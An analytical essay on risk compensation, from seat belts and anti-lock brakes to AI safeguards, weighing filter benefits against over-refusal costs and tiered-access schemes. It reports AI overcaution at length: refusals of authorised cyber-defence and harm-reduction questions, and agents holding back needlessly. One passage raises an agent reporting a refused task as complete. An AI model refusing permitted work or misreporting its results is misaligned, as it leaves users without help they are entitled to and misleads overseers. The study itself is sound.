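When Newfoundland began enforcing a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, while it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no law. Researchers observed drivers' speed, following distance, left turns in front of traffic and stopping at amber lights in both provinces. Driving changed in much the same way in both, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways. However, a smaller experiment in 1994 found that people who didn't normally wear belts drove faster when they wore one, so the effect of belts on driving may depend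 on whether the driver is used to them.

### Risk homeostasis and anti-lock brakes

In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed *risk homeostasis*, a stronger claim than Peltzman's. Peltzman expected drivers to trade some of their extra safety for speed, but his theory did not specify how much. Wilde argued that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to stay at it. In the offset model, this means that a always ends up equal to s/(1 − s), however effective the device is. If Wilde is right, only a measure that lowers the target, such as a reward for driving without accidents, can reduce harm for long.

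Wilde's favourite example was Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Insurance claims fell by 40% and returned to normal over the next six weeks, while deaths took about two years to return to normal. This shows that people take more care when a road feels dangerous and relax as they get used to it. But it doesn't show that drivers cancel out every lasting safety improvement, which Wilde needed to show.

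Long-run US road deaths count heavily against risk homeostasis. Deaths per person fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012. Deaths per mile fell even faster, but they are a poor test because people could keep their own risk constant by driving more miles. A defender of homeostasis can always reply that people's target level of risk must have fallen, but this makes the theory untestable unless someone measures the target separately.

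Wilde's best experimental evidence for risk compensation came from anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer while braking hard. In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes. Over three years, the cabs with them had slightly more crashes, and Wilde concluded that their drivers had offset the extra safety by taking more risks.

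Other evidence on anti-lock brakes is mixed. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) compared taxis on the road and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely, while airbags had no comparable effect. However, an on-road study by the US agency NHTSA found that drivers with anti-lock brakes did not drive faster, accelerate harder or brake harder than other drivers, which contradicted earlier test-track studies.

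Equal crash rates can also have causes other than risk-taking. Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* compared seven General Motors models that had no anti-lock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. It separated crashes by type because the brakes clearly worked on test tracks but had a less clear effect in traffic. A 2004 study found that cars with anti-lock brakes had 18% fewer crashes with other vehicles but 35% more crashes in which they left the road. A driver who can steer during an emergency stop may swerve into a ditch instead of hitting the car ahead, so the total number of crashes may hardly change even if nobody has become less careful.

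Studies of privately owned cars have the further problem that buyers choose their safety equipment. Reason's *Nanny State* (1996) reported research by Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner, who found that drivers of cars with airbags both had and caused more accidents. Aggressive drivers may have been more likely to buy airbags, but *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and anti-lock brakes. It also found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. Careful drivers with better equipment should have had fewer of both, so this is fairly good evidence of compensation. However, Winston and colleagues inferred faster driving from the lack of benefit, and a non-significant effect may be a real one that the data were too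 limited to detect.

Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026), in *AI at the Wheel*, found better results for a newer technology, driver-assistance systems that use AI to brake in an emergency or warn a driver who is drifting out of lane. Using records of every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018, including those that never crashed, they compared versions of the same model with and without the systems. The systems cut a motorist's risk of an accident by 11–14% and of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. These figures already include the effect of any extra risks drivers took, so risk compensation fell well short of cancelling the benefit, though the method can't show how much of it was lost.

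By contrast, there is no convincing evidence that systems which steer and control speed continuously prevent crashes on real roads, and drivers have misused them. A likely reason is that emergency braking acts so rarely that the driver has to keep driving, while continuous steering lets the driver stop steering. This difference matters for AI assistants, which can do a whole task while the user's attention is elsewhere.

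### Helmets, face coverings, HIV drugs and medicine caps

Tim Gamble and Ian Walker reported in 2016 that wearing a bicycle helmet could make people take more risks even when it gave them no protection. They asked 80 adults to wear either a helmet or a baseball cap, supposedly to hold an eye-tracking device, while playing a computer game. Players earned more by inflating a virtual balloon further but lost the money if it burst. Those in helmets took more risks. Since a helmet cannot prevent such losses, the effect would come from a general feeling of safety rather than a calculation about the danger at hand.

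The finding has not held up well. Barbara Schmidt and colleagues used a different gambling game in 2019 and did not find that people in helmets generally made riskier choices, although the wearers' brain recordings suggested less careful control. In the same year, Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three were mixed, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it.

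During the Covid-19 pandemic, some health officials worried that masks would make people careless about other precautions. A large randomised trial in Bangladesh found no such effect. In villages where researchers promoted masks, 29% of people kept their distance from others, compared with 24% elsewhere. American phone data suggested the opposite, as people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after their state required masks. The trial is stronger evidence about wearing a mask, because it assigned villages at random. People may also take a government order as a sign that it's safe to go out, and many states were reopening businesses around the same time.

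The best evidence on HIV prevention comes from PrEP, a drug that uninfected people take to avoid catching the virus. Researchers need an open trial to detect compensation, since participants who don't know whether they have the real drug can't change their behaviour in response to it. The English PROUD trial gave PrEP to some men at once and to others a year later, and everyone knew which group they were in. New HIV infections were 86% lower in the first group, a figure that includes the effect of any change in behaviour. About half of each group caught another sexually transmitted infection. However, a 2018 review of many studies found higher rates of rectal chlamydia among men on PrEP, though these men were also tested more often.

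PrEP doesn't protect against other sexually transmitted infections, just as safety devices for drivers don't protect pedestrians. A person who reasonably stops worrying about HIV may take more risks with those other infections. An analyst who counted only HIV infections would have missed that harm.

The economist Kip Viscusi described a similar spillover with medicine bottles. In the 1970s the US government required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other products. In 1984 Viscusi reported that aspirin poisonings among young children had not fallen below their existing trend, and that poisonings from related products without the caps had increased. He called this a "lulling effect". Parents who trusted the caps might keep medicines within a child's reach, and many left the awkward caps off. He estimated about 3,500 additional poisonings a year from painkillers.

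Later evidence on deaths was much more favourable to the caps. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 1996 that child-resistant packaging had reduced the rate of child deaths from prescription medicines by about 45%, preventing 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. The two studies covered different products and outcomes, so Viscusi could be right about parents' habits while the caps still saved lives.

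### When compensation is large

These cases vary too much for one offset to apply everywhere, but they fit James Hedlund's argument, in a 2000 review of the research, that people compensate for a safety measure only when they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behavior, and they are able to change it.

Taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes met all of these conditions. They could feel the brakes working, they earned more by getting through traffic quickly, and they chose how closely to follow the car in front. Passive protection that works unnoticed, such as a collapsible steering column, has the further advantage of not reminding drivers that they are protected. People also need time to learn that they are safer, so a study that ends after a few months may find less compensation than eventually occurs.

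The gain from riskier behaviour matters most when caution keeps people from something they badly want. Racing drivers win by going slightly faster, so fear of injury always holds them back. A commuter who already drives at roughly their preferred speed has little reason to speed up when given more protection. Levees are an extreme case of people controlling their own exposure to a risk. People build homes on land that a levee seems to make safe, and a flood that breaks through can then do more damage than if nobody had built the levee.

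### Whether AI users check less

Applied to AI, these conditions give very different answers for different safeguards. The main requirement is that the protected person knows about the safeguard and has a precaution to drop:

| Safeguard | Who feels protected | Precaution they might drop | Room for compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to help with a poisoning | Nobody, since the intended victim doesn't know of it | None | Almost none |
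| Filter on dangerous medical advice | The user | Checking the advice with a professional or another source | Considerable |
| Teenage settings with parental alerts | The parent | Supervising the child's use | Considerable |
| Sandbox and approval prompts for an AI agent | The user | Limiting the agent's access and reading each request | Large |

For deliberate misuse, R from users should therefore be close to zero. Peltzman's argument gives no reason to expect that an assistant's refusal to help with a nerve agent will make the public careless about nerve agents. Risk compensation is a danger with advice and delegated tasks, where users immediately save time by not checking the output.

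Parental alerts could make parents less careful, as Viscusi argued child-resistant bottle caps did. The alerts often failed in Common Sense Media's tests, so a parent who checks a child's phone less because of them could leave the child less protected than if the parent had never turned them on. Nobody seems to have measured whether parents with alerts check phones less.

A user can also trust an assistant more because it has become more accurate, and this is a different matter. Let e be the share of answers with a harmful error and v the share that the user checks, and suppose that checking catches every error. The share of answers that can do damage is:

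e × (1 − v)

Suppose a better model cuts e from 10% to 5%, and users respond by checking 20% of answers instead of 50%. Damaging answers fall from 5% to 4%. The drop in checking offsets 60% of the reduction users would otherwise have seen, but they are still better off and have saved a lot of effort. Now suppose e stays at 10% while a reassuring label lowers checking from 50% to 40%. Damaging answers rise from 5% to 6%, with no improvement in the model to offset the extra harm. The second case applies if people trust an assistant's tax advice more because they have seen its filter for weapons questions work, since that filter doesn't make the tax advice more accurate.

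Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI help with judging job applications. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with a worse one. The better AI really was more accurate, but the recruiters' reduced effort more than offset that advantage. This result may not be typical, because the task was artificial and the recruiters had no chance to learn from bad hires.

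There is less evidence on reassurance that comes without better accuracy. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in 2023 and found that a certification label made them trust AI more and say they were more willing to use it. The survey measured attitudes, and people who are willing to use a tool may still check its answers. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without one. Readers seem to have taken the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story. Users of an assistant that sometimes refuses or adds a caution might similarly assume that it has vetted everything else.

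A warning can also make people more careful when it appears in the doubtful answer. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people AI answers to medical questions. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Developers who want a warning to increase checking probably need to attach it to the answers that are likely to be wrong. A general notice at the bottom of every conversation doesn't show users which answers to check.

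A fairly simple experiment could estimate R among users. Researchers would give everyone the same assistant with the same errors, show a random half of them a safeguard or safety claim, and record how often each group checked the answers and acted on wrong ones. No published study appears to have done this with default safeguards and followed people for long enough to see their habits change. Until one does, any figure for R among users is a guess based on evidence from other fields.

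### How developers might compensate

Companies can also compensate for safeguards by releasing more capable models. For example, training from human feedback makes a model more reliable, so a company may become comfortable releasing one it would otherwise have held back. The economist Philip Trammell modeled this choice, assuming that a released AI system either causes an existential catastrophe or does no harm.

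Let C be how capable the system is or how widely the company deploys it, and S the amount of safety work that others have done. In the simplest version, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. More capability lowers this chance and more safety work raises it. If the world survives, the company's payoff is C + k, where k is how much better life without the system is than the catastrophe. The company chooses C to maximise:

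(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

One more unit of capability raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The company adds capability until these proportions are equal, at C = S − k, or releases nothing if S is less than k. If it releases something, substituting this value of C into the survival formula gives a chance of survival of e^(k/S − 1).

If k is zero, the company increases C exactly enough to keep the chance of survival constant at about 37%, so the offset is complete, as in Wilde's theory. If k is positive, which is the more natural assumption, more safety work lowers the chance of survival, because a company with something to lose stays out of a very dangerous market until safety work makes entry worthwhile. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in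 crashes.

Planes eventually became very safe, however, and the model can explain that too. There is a limit to what an airline gains from flying recklessly, and once C reaches a ceiling, further safety work can only help. With k = 1 and a ceiling of 4, for example, the model gives:

| Safety work (S) | Capability released (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
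| 5 | 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 4 | 67% |
| 40 | 4 | 90% |

These percentages illustrate the shape of the relationship and are not forecasts. As safety work increases, the chance of survival falls while the company responds by taking more risk, then rises once the company has nothing more to gain from doing so. Where AI companies are on that curve depends on how much they are holding back. If they would release the same models at the same time regardless of safety work, they have no restraint to relax, and the work improves the chance of survival. Trammell thinks this is largely true at present but could change as systems become both more valuable and more dangerous.

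The model has a single company that understands the risk, and it leaves out competition. Competition probably makes compensation worse, as do clauses that let companies match a rival's weaker safeguards. A company that overestimates its safeguards may compensate for protection it doesn't have. Companies also take time to respond, and the world is safer in the meantime. The model covers only work that makes a system safer to use, whereas tests that reveal a danger can give a company a reason to hold back.

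In this model, the harm from the released system is a single disaster that either happens or doesn't, while default safeguards mostly address smaller and more frequent harms. The model's logic still applies to at least one case, Anthropic's biology classifier, which let the company release Claude Fable 5 earlier, by weeks or months.

A safeguard can add harm if it leads a company to release a model earlier, even when it prevents most of the harm the model would otherwise cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would have caused 100 units of harm in the months gained by early release, and that its classifier prevents 95. The usual calculation credits the classifier with preventing 95 units. But if Anthropic would not have released the model in those months without the classifier, the model would have caused no harm, so the early release added 5 units. The benefits of having the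 model sooner may easily justify those 5 units. Outsiders can't estimate B, the harm without the safeguard, unless companies disclose which models they would have delayed.

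## The cost of refusing legitimate requests

A classifier that lets a company release a model sooner also blocks some people who would have benefited from the model. Their loss is K, the harm from over-refusal.

### Why rare misuse means many false alarms

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. It blocks 90 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. This happens because legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones 9,999 to 1, so even a low error rate blocks many of them.

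In general:

Legitimate requests blocked per harmful request stopped = f × (1 − p) / (t × p)

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, t is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. In the example, the filter blocks about 56 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Raising t from 90% to 99% only lowers that number to about 51, while cutting f from 0.5% to 0.05% lowers it to less than 6. If misuse were ten times rarer, the original filter would block about 556 legitimate requests for each harmful one.

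Even at a ratio of 56, the filter is worth having if stopping one harmful request prevents more than 56 times as much harm as the average wrongful refusal causes. If half the blocked harm reappears elsewhere (d = 0.5), the threshold doubles to about 111.

Suppose a filter blocks 90 harmful requests and wrongly refuses about 5,000 legitimate ones. If each wrongful refusal wastes five minutes, users lose about 420 hours in total. If one harmful request in 1,000 would have led to a death, the filter prevents 0.09 expected deaths. At 40 lost years per death, that saves about 31,500 hours of life, which easily justifies the filter even if half the harm moves elsewhere. But if one wrongful refusal in 10,000 also leads to a death, perhaps because someone delays seeing a doctor, the filter causes 0.5 expected deaths to prevent 0.09. Whether the filter is justified therefore depends almost entirely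 on a few serious cases, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

### Testing for over-refusal

XSTest, the first test designed for over-refusal, has 250 handwritten prompts that are safe but look unsafe, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. OR-Bench later expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) report in *RefusalBench* that, across 32 models, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more safe requests.

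In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran ten public test sets on six recent models and found that they refused few prompts from the classic over-refusal tests. On a harder subset of OR-Bench, however, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused 6.2%. Testing the model alone would therefore have missed most of the blocks a user would encounter.

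Refusal rates differ much more between models on specialised subjects. In May 2026 Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in sets of three. The prompts in each set asked for the same task but with different targets, such as an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin. The models' refusal rates ranged from less than 1% to about 95%.

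Because a model can reach a high rate by refusing everything, Weidener and colleagues also calculated a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of high-risk prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

Kimi K2.6 refused most often, at 94.9%. The prompts were split into three equal groups, so it must have refused at least 85% of the harmless ones, and its J can't exceed about 0.15. Grok 4.20 had the best J, 0.79, but ranked seventh for overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at spotting the high-risk prompts. J may understate over-refusal, because the high-risk prompts also described legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote.

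AI agents also err towards caution. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested whether workplace agents could tell when to act and when to hold back. They wrongly held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted, and wrongly acted in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. About half of the 106 cases specifically tested for needless caution, so agents would probably hold back less often in routine office work.

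The same applies to every test of this kind, because the designers look for requests near the boundary. If one real request in 100 resembled the hard OR-Bench prompts, and Opus 5 refused 24% of those, users would see a refusal about once every 400 requests. Only the companies have the logs to calculate the real figure, and they tend to publish relative changes. For example, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises programmers about 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards but gives no starting rate. Some of the improvement comes from a rule change, because Fable 5.1 may search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked.

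### Refusals during a cyber-defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 real requests made under pressure at the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised the students' work, so nearly every refusal should count as a mistake.

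The models refused 12.2% of the requests, a figure that includes deflections and answers too vague to use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The tasks mattered even more:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker uses them) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
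| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary on Scale's website, Campbell (2026) calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. But the overall refusal rate was 12.2%, so only about 5% of the requests can have contained such words, and nearly nine in ten refusals must have been of requests without them. Campbell and colleagues also predicted refusals fairly well from the meaning of the whole request, but barely better than chance from the listed words and claims of authorisation. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to an attack, which is harder to fix than reliance on a list of forbidden words.

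The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the defending team or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues reworded requests to remove those mentions, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The models also refused 50% of requests that had both a suspicious word and a claim of permission, but this is weak evidence because, judging from the other rates, only about ten requests had both.

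*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small experiment that supports the same conclusion. The experiment used a harmless paraphrasing task with 100 prompts, run three times on each of four models. Adding the phrase in the title made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave incomplete answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. These results are only suggestive, because they cover one task and models that are now old.

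A reasonable explanation for this pattern is that attackers also type "I'm authorised". If they do so more often than defenders, the phrase is evidence of bad intent. An honest user can't fix this by explaining more fully, because a liar can give the same explanation.

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals therefore favour attackers, who can choose unrestricted tools, over defenders, whose employers expect them to use approved ones. They are probably right about defenders but go too far in saying that attackers face no constraints, since the novices on cybercrime forums struggled with weak unrestricted models and jailbreaks that soon stopped working. The models in the competition date from 2024, so the 12.2% is a poor guide to current assistants. Refusals were concentrated in defensive work that resembles an attack, and that pattern is more likely to have lasted, because Fable 5.1's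 safeguards still redirect penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission.

### Health questions and unequal refusal

Fable 5's first biology classifier also flagged patients' questions about symptoms and lab results, judging by the improvements Anthropic announced for its August update. Most of these users probably lost little, because the system switched them to Opus 5, which can explain a blood test well.

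A flat refusal is riskier in *harm reduction*, advice that makes drug use less dangerous for people who are going to use drugs anyway. Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together may already have both, and after a refusal they can still take them, without a warning. Weidener and colleagues cite a test by Noever and McKee in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances, while a Mistral model tried to answer them all. Whether a drug user got any answer could therefore depend on which assistant they used. Some of the questions may have warranted refusal, so the 73% isn't a rate of over-refusal.

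Similarly, age-based settings that block sexual content may also block a 16-year-old's question about contraception, because the two use many of the same words. The teenager may have no adult they are willing to ask instead.

An average refusal rate can also hide large differences between groups. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of requests from nine-tenths of its users and 1.4% from the remaining tenth, the average is still 0.5%. The smaller group could be people who write in a language or dialect that the filter's developers tested less. Pan and Xu, also cited by Weidener and colleagues, found that models from Chinese developers refused politically sensitive content in Chinese much more often than models from elsewhere. That finding compares developers on political subjects, so it doesn't show whether harmless medical questions are refused more often in one language than another. Researchers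 could test this by translating the same questions and comparing the refusals.

Even when an assistant refuses every group at the same rate, the refusals can harm some groups more than others. A patient with a family doctor can ask the doctor instead, while an uninsured patient may have nobody else to ask.

### When inconvenience becomes harm

Most wrongful refusals cost a few minutes. The following formula separates those from the ones that do damage:

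K = W × u × L

W is the number of legitimate requests that the safeguard blocks, u is the share of blocked users who don't find equally good help in time, and L is the average loss to those who don't. If the filter in the earlier example blocks 5,000 legitimate requests and 90% of those users find the answer elsewhere, 500 don't find it. If one in 100 of those 500 leaves a security hole open as a result, five holes stay open because of the filter.

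When other tools are good and easy to find, attackers switch to them, which raises d, but legitimate users can switch too, which lowers u. A safeguard that people can easily avoid may therefore do little good and little harm. The worst case is when attackers can switch but legitimate users can't, such as a nurse whose hospital permits only one assistant.

Rewording a refused request solves the problem for some people. Many refusals apply to material that someone could use directly, such as instructions or code. When Jordan rewrote 265 requests for such material to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263. A student who wants to understand a computer virus can therefore get an answer after losing a minute, but an engineer who needs a working script to remove it may still have nothing, and even a short delay can matter during an attack. Partial answers, including OpenAI's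 safe completions, should reduce L more for the student than for the engineer.

Refusals are harder to recover from in automated work. Campbell and colleagues warn that a defensive AI agent might encounter a refusal, leave the system exposed and still report the task as complete. In biology, a refusal at one step can stop an entire automated design process. Weidener and colleagues cite a test in which three of six models refused every protein-design task.

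Refusals can also delay or prevent benefits. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the protein binders that Claude Mythos 5.1 designed worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10–15%. Binders are proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. If a laboratory that is blocked from using the model takes an extra year to find a drug, the patients who needed it will never know that a filter was partly responsible. But the loss is less than the model's whole value, since researchers can use other methods. Similarly, experienced programmers' output didn't clearly fall when Italy banned ChatGPT.

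### Checking the user instead of the request

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a filter cannot always tell a legitimate request from a harmful one by its text alone, because the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A filter strict enough to stop attackers will therefore block honest users too. The paper proposes detecting ambiguous requests and using verified information about the person asking to decide whether to answer.

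Tiered access could greatly reduce the number of legitimate requests blocked per harmful one in the earlier example. Suppose professionals made 4,000 of the 5,000 blocked legitimate requests and verification unblocks all of them, but impostors who pass the checks get two of the 90 blocked harmful requests through. The filter would then block 1,000 legitimate requests and 88 harmful ones, or about 11 legitimate requests for each harmful one, down from 56. If impostors got half of the 90 harmful requests through, the ratio would be about 22, still well below 56, but the filter would prevent only half as much misuse as before.

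OpenAI began piloting this approach for security work in February 2026, alongside stronger baseline safeguards for everyone (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). By April, Axios reported that the company was focusing less on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying who could use them (*OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). OpenAI's scheme, now called Daybreak Trusted Access, has two tiers, while Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three. Both companies also have schemes for biology, and OpenAI lists the requirements for its scheme in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

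| Scheme | Who can qualify | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individual adults, companies, governments | Fewer refusals for defensive work on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to some specialised cyber models |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities |
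| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, normally with up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, with up to 25 users | The riskiest tests, on systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI biology access | Vetted research organisations | Mainline models for the biology research they described |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals, starting with a first group enrolled with the US government | Claude Mythos with safeguards designed for research |

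Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. Daybreak's reduced refusals stay off until someone turns them on. Anthropic prohibits extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier, and warns approved users that its filters may wrongly block some permitted work.

The companies have published far more about their rules than their results. OpenAI's cyber scheme was expanding in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, 2026). Anthropic's most restricted programme, Project Glasswing, started with about 50 participants and added 150 in June (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). These figures measure how many participants the companies admitted. To estimate the effect on K, the companies would also need to publish how often they still block approved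 users, how many qualified applicants they turn down, and how often users misuse their access.

Anthropic also offers a middle route, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A customer can have the model scan its software and suggest repairs, but cannot give the model other instructions. This lets a company benefit from a powerful model without passing the strictest checks, but only for tasks already built into a product.

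### Privacy, exclusion and impersonation

Verification has drawbacks that a universal default avoids. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and normally requires everyone in its cyber programme to let it retain their data. A security team might reasonably hesitate to leave a record of its weaknesses with another company. Anthropic is developing a system that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. An identity check could also deter the people who most need answers to questions about drug use or sexual health.

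The rules also exclude some legitimate users. Anthropic doesn't offer cyber verification on its free plan. To qualify for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. An October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* rules listed other possible grounds for exclusion, including the legal environment where an organisation operates and a focus on military, intelligence or police customers. At launch, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations.

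OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". Its biology access is for organisations, which must have controls against misuse by their own staff. They must also cover certain costs if someone breaks the terms, unless they are governments barred by law from agreeing to this. A university can meet these conditions more easily than an independent biologist. Location is less of a barrier to using GPT‑Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model, which became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

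Impersonation is the main threat to the benefits. An attacker might forge documents, steal an approved user's login or be a real scientist with a harmful aim. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of possible weapons-related biology research and said it had banned accounts, as reported in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The researchers had got around geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, but Anthropic didn't know whether they meant to make a weapon, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The cases show that some users will hide who they are, and that a ban could easily hit an honest scientist who used a workaround because their country had no legal access.

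Identity checks make deception harder, and secure logins make stolen accounts less useful. But a verified account is a more attractive target for theft because its user can do more. An impostor can cause more damage when the top tier has fewer restrictions, which is a good reason to keep that tier small even if some qualified people have to wait.

Tiered access seems best suited to cybersecurity, where many professionals need restricted help and can prove what they do. It works less well in an emergency, because a company has to apply before an attack begins. Anthropic aims to review Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but demand currently makes the waits longer.

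A universal default is simpler, requires no documents and treats an anonymous user like everyone else. It makes the most sense when the possible harm is extreme and few people have a legitimate need, or when the blocked user gets a nearly equal answer from another model. It is also the only protection most people will ever use. Nobody will apply in advance for permission to ask about a pill their child has just swallowed, so for parents and patients the harm from over-refusal depends on how well the default works.

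## Estimating the net effect

The equation for net harm can show when a safeguard stops being worthwhile, even before anyone has measured its terms. Take some invented numbers. An assistant would cause 1,000 units of harm a year without a safeguard (B), and the safeguard prevents 60% of that within the assistant (c). Elsewhere, 30% of the blocked harm reappears (d = 0.3). People who feel protected cause 50 units by taking less care (R), and mistaken refusals cause 100 (K). The safeguard then avoids 270 units:

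1,000 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) − 50 − 100 = 270

If d is 0.9 and everything else stays the same, the safeguard prevents only 60 units of harm overall and causes 150, a net increase of 90 units.

The break-even displacement ratio, d*, is the value of d at which the harm prevented equals the harm caused:

B × c × (1 − d*) = R + K

Dividing both sides by cB and rearranging gives:

d* = 1 − (R + K) / (cB)

Here d* is 1 − 150/600 = 0.75, so an analyst needs only good evidence that d is above or below 0.75, not its exact value.

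When d is 0.9, even a filter that blocked everything (c = 1) would add 50 units of harm. Reducing mistaken refusals helps at any level of displacement, and halving K would raise d* to 0.83. If R + K exceeds cB, d* is negative, and the safeguard does net harm even if every blocked user gives up.

### Three worked cases

In the table below, the ranges for c and d are judgements based on the evidence about each kind of misuse. The values of B, R and K are invented. A positive result means the safeguard reduces total harm.

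| Case | B | c | d | R | K | Worst result | Middle result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive image abuse | 1,000 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.1–0.4 | 0–10 | 10–50 | +300 | +490 | +710 |
| Novice cybercrime | 1,000 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.3–0.7 | 0–20 | 50–300 | −230 | +65 | +440 |
| Catastrophic attack by a skilled group | 10–10,000 | 0.3–0.9 | 0.3–0.8 | 0 | 20–200 | −199 | +160 | +6,280 |

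The middle results use the midpoint of each range, except that B is 1,000 in the last case.

### Impulsive image abuse

The estimate of c is based on images generated by Grok. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% of the images Grok posted on X in the last week of December 2025 showed people in minimal clothing. By mid-January the share was below 10%, a fall of at least four-fifths. Not all of those images were abusive, and X had also limited image generation to paying subscribers on January 9, so the filters may not account for the whole fall.

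Some abuse continued. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March in which Grok made an image. In about 3% of them, Grok produced a sexualised image of a real person without that person's consent. Many users asked for small changes, such as a more revealing outfit, which a filter that detects only nudity would miss. The 3% and the 53% measure different things, so the difference between them isn't an estimate of c.

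There are two reasons to expect a low d. Grok made more than 4.4 million images in nine days around the new year, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine, which suggests that many users were new. *Grok'd*, by CIR, a research group that investigates online abuse, adds that abuse of image tools with basic filters had been far less visible, though Grok's images are also more public. Grok's separate website and app still produced much more explicit images, so users had a substitute from the same company.

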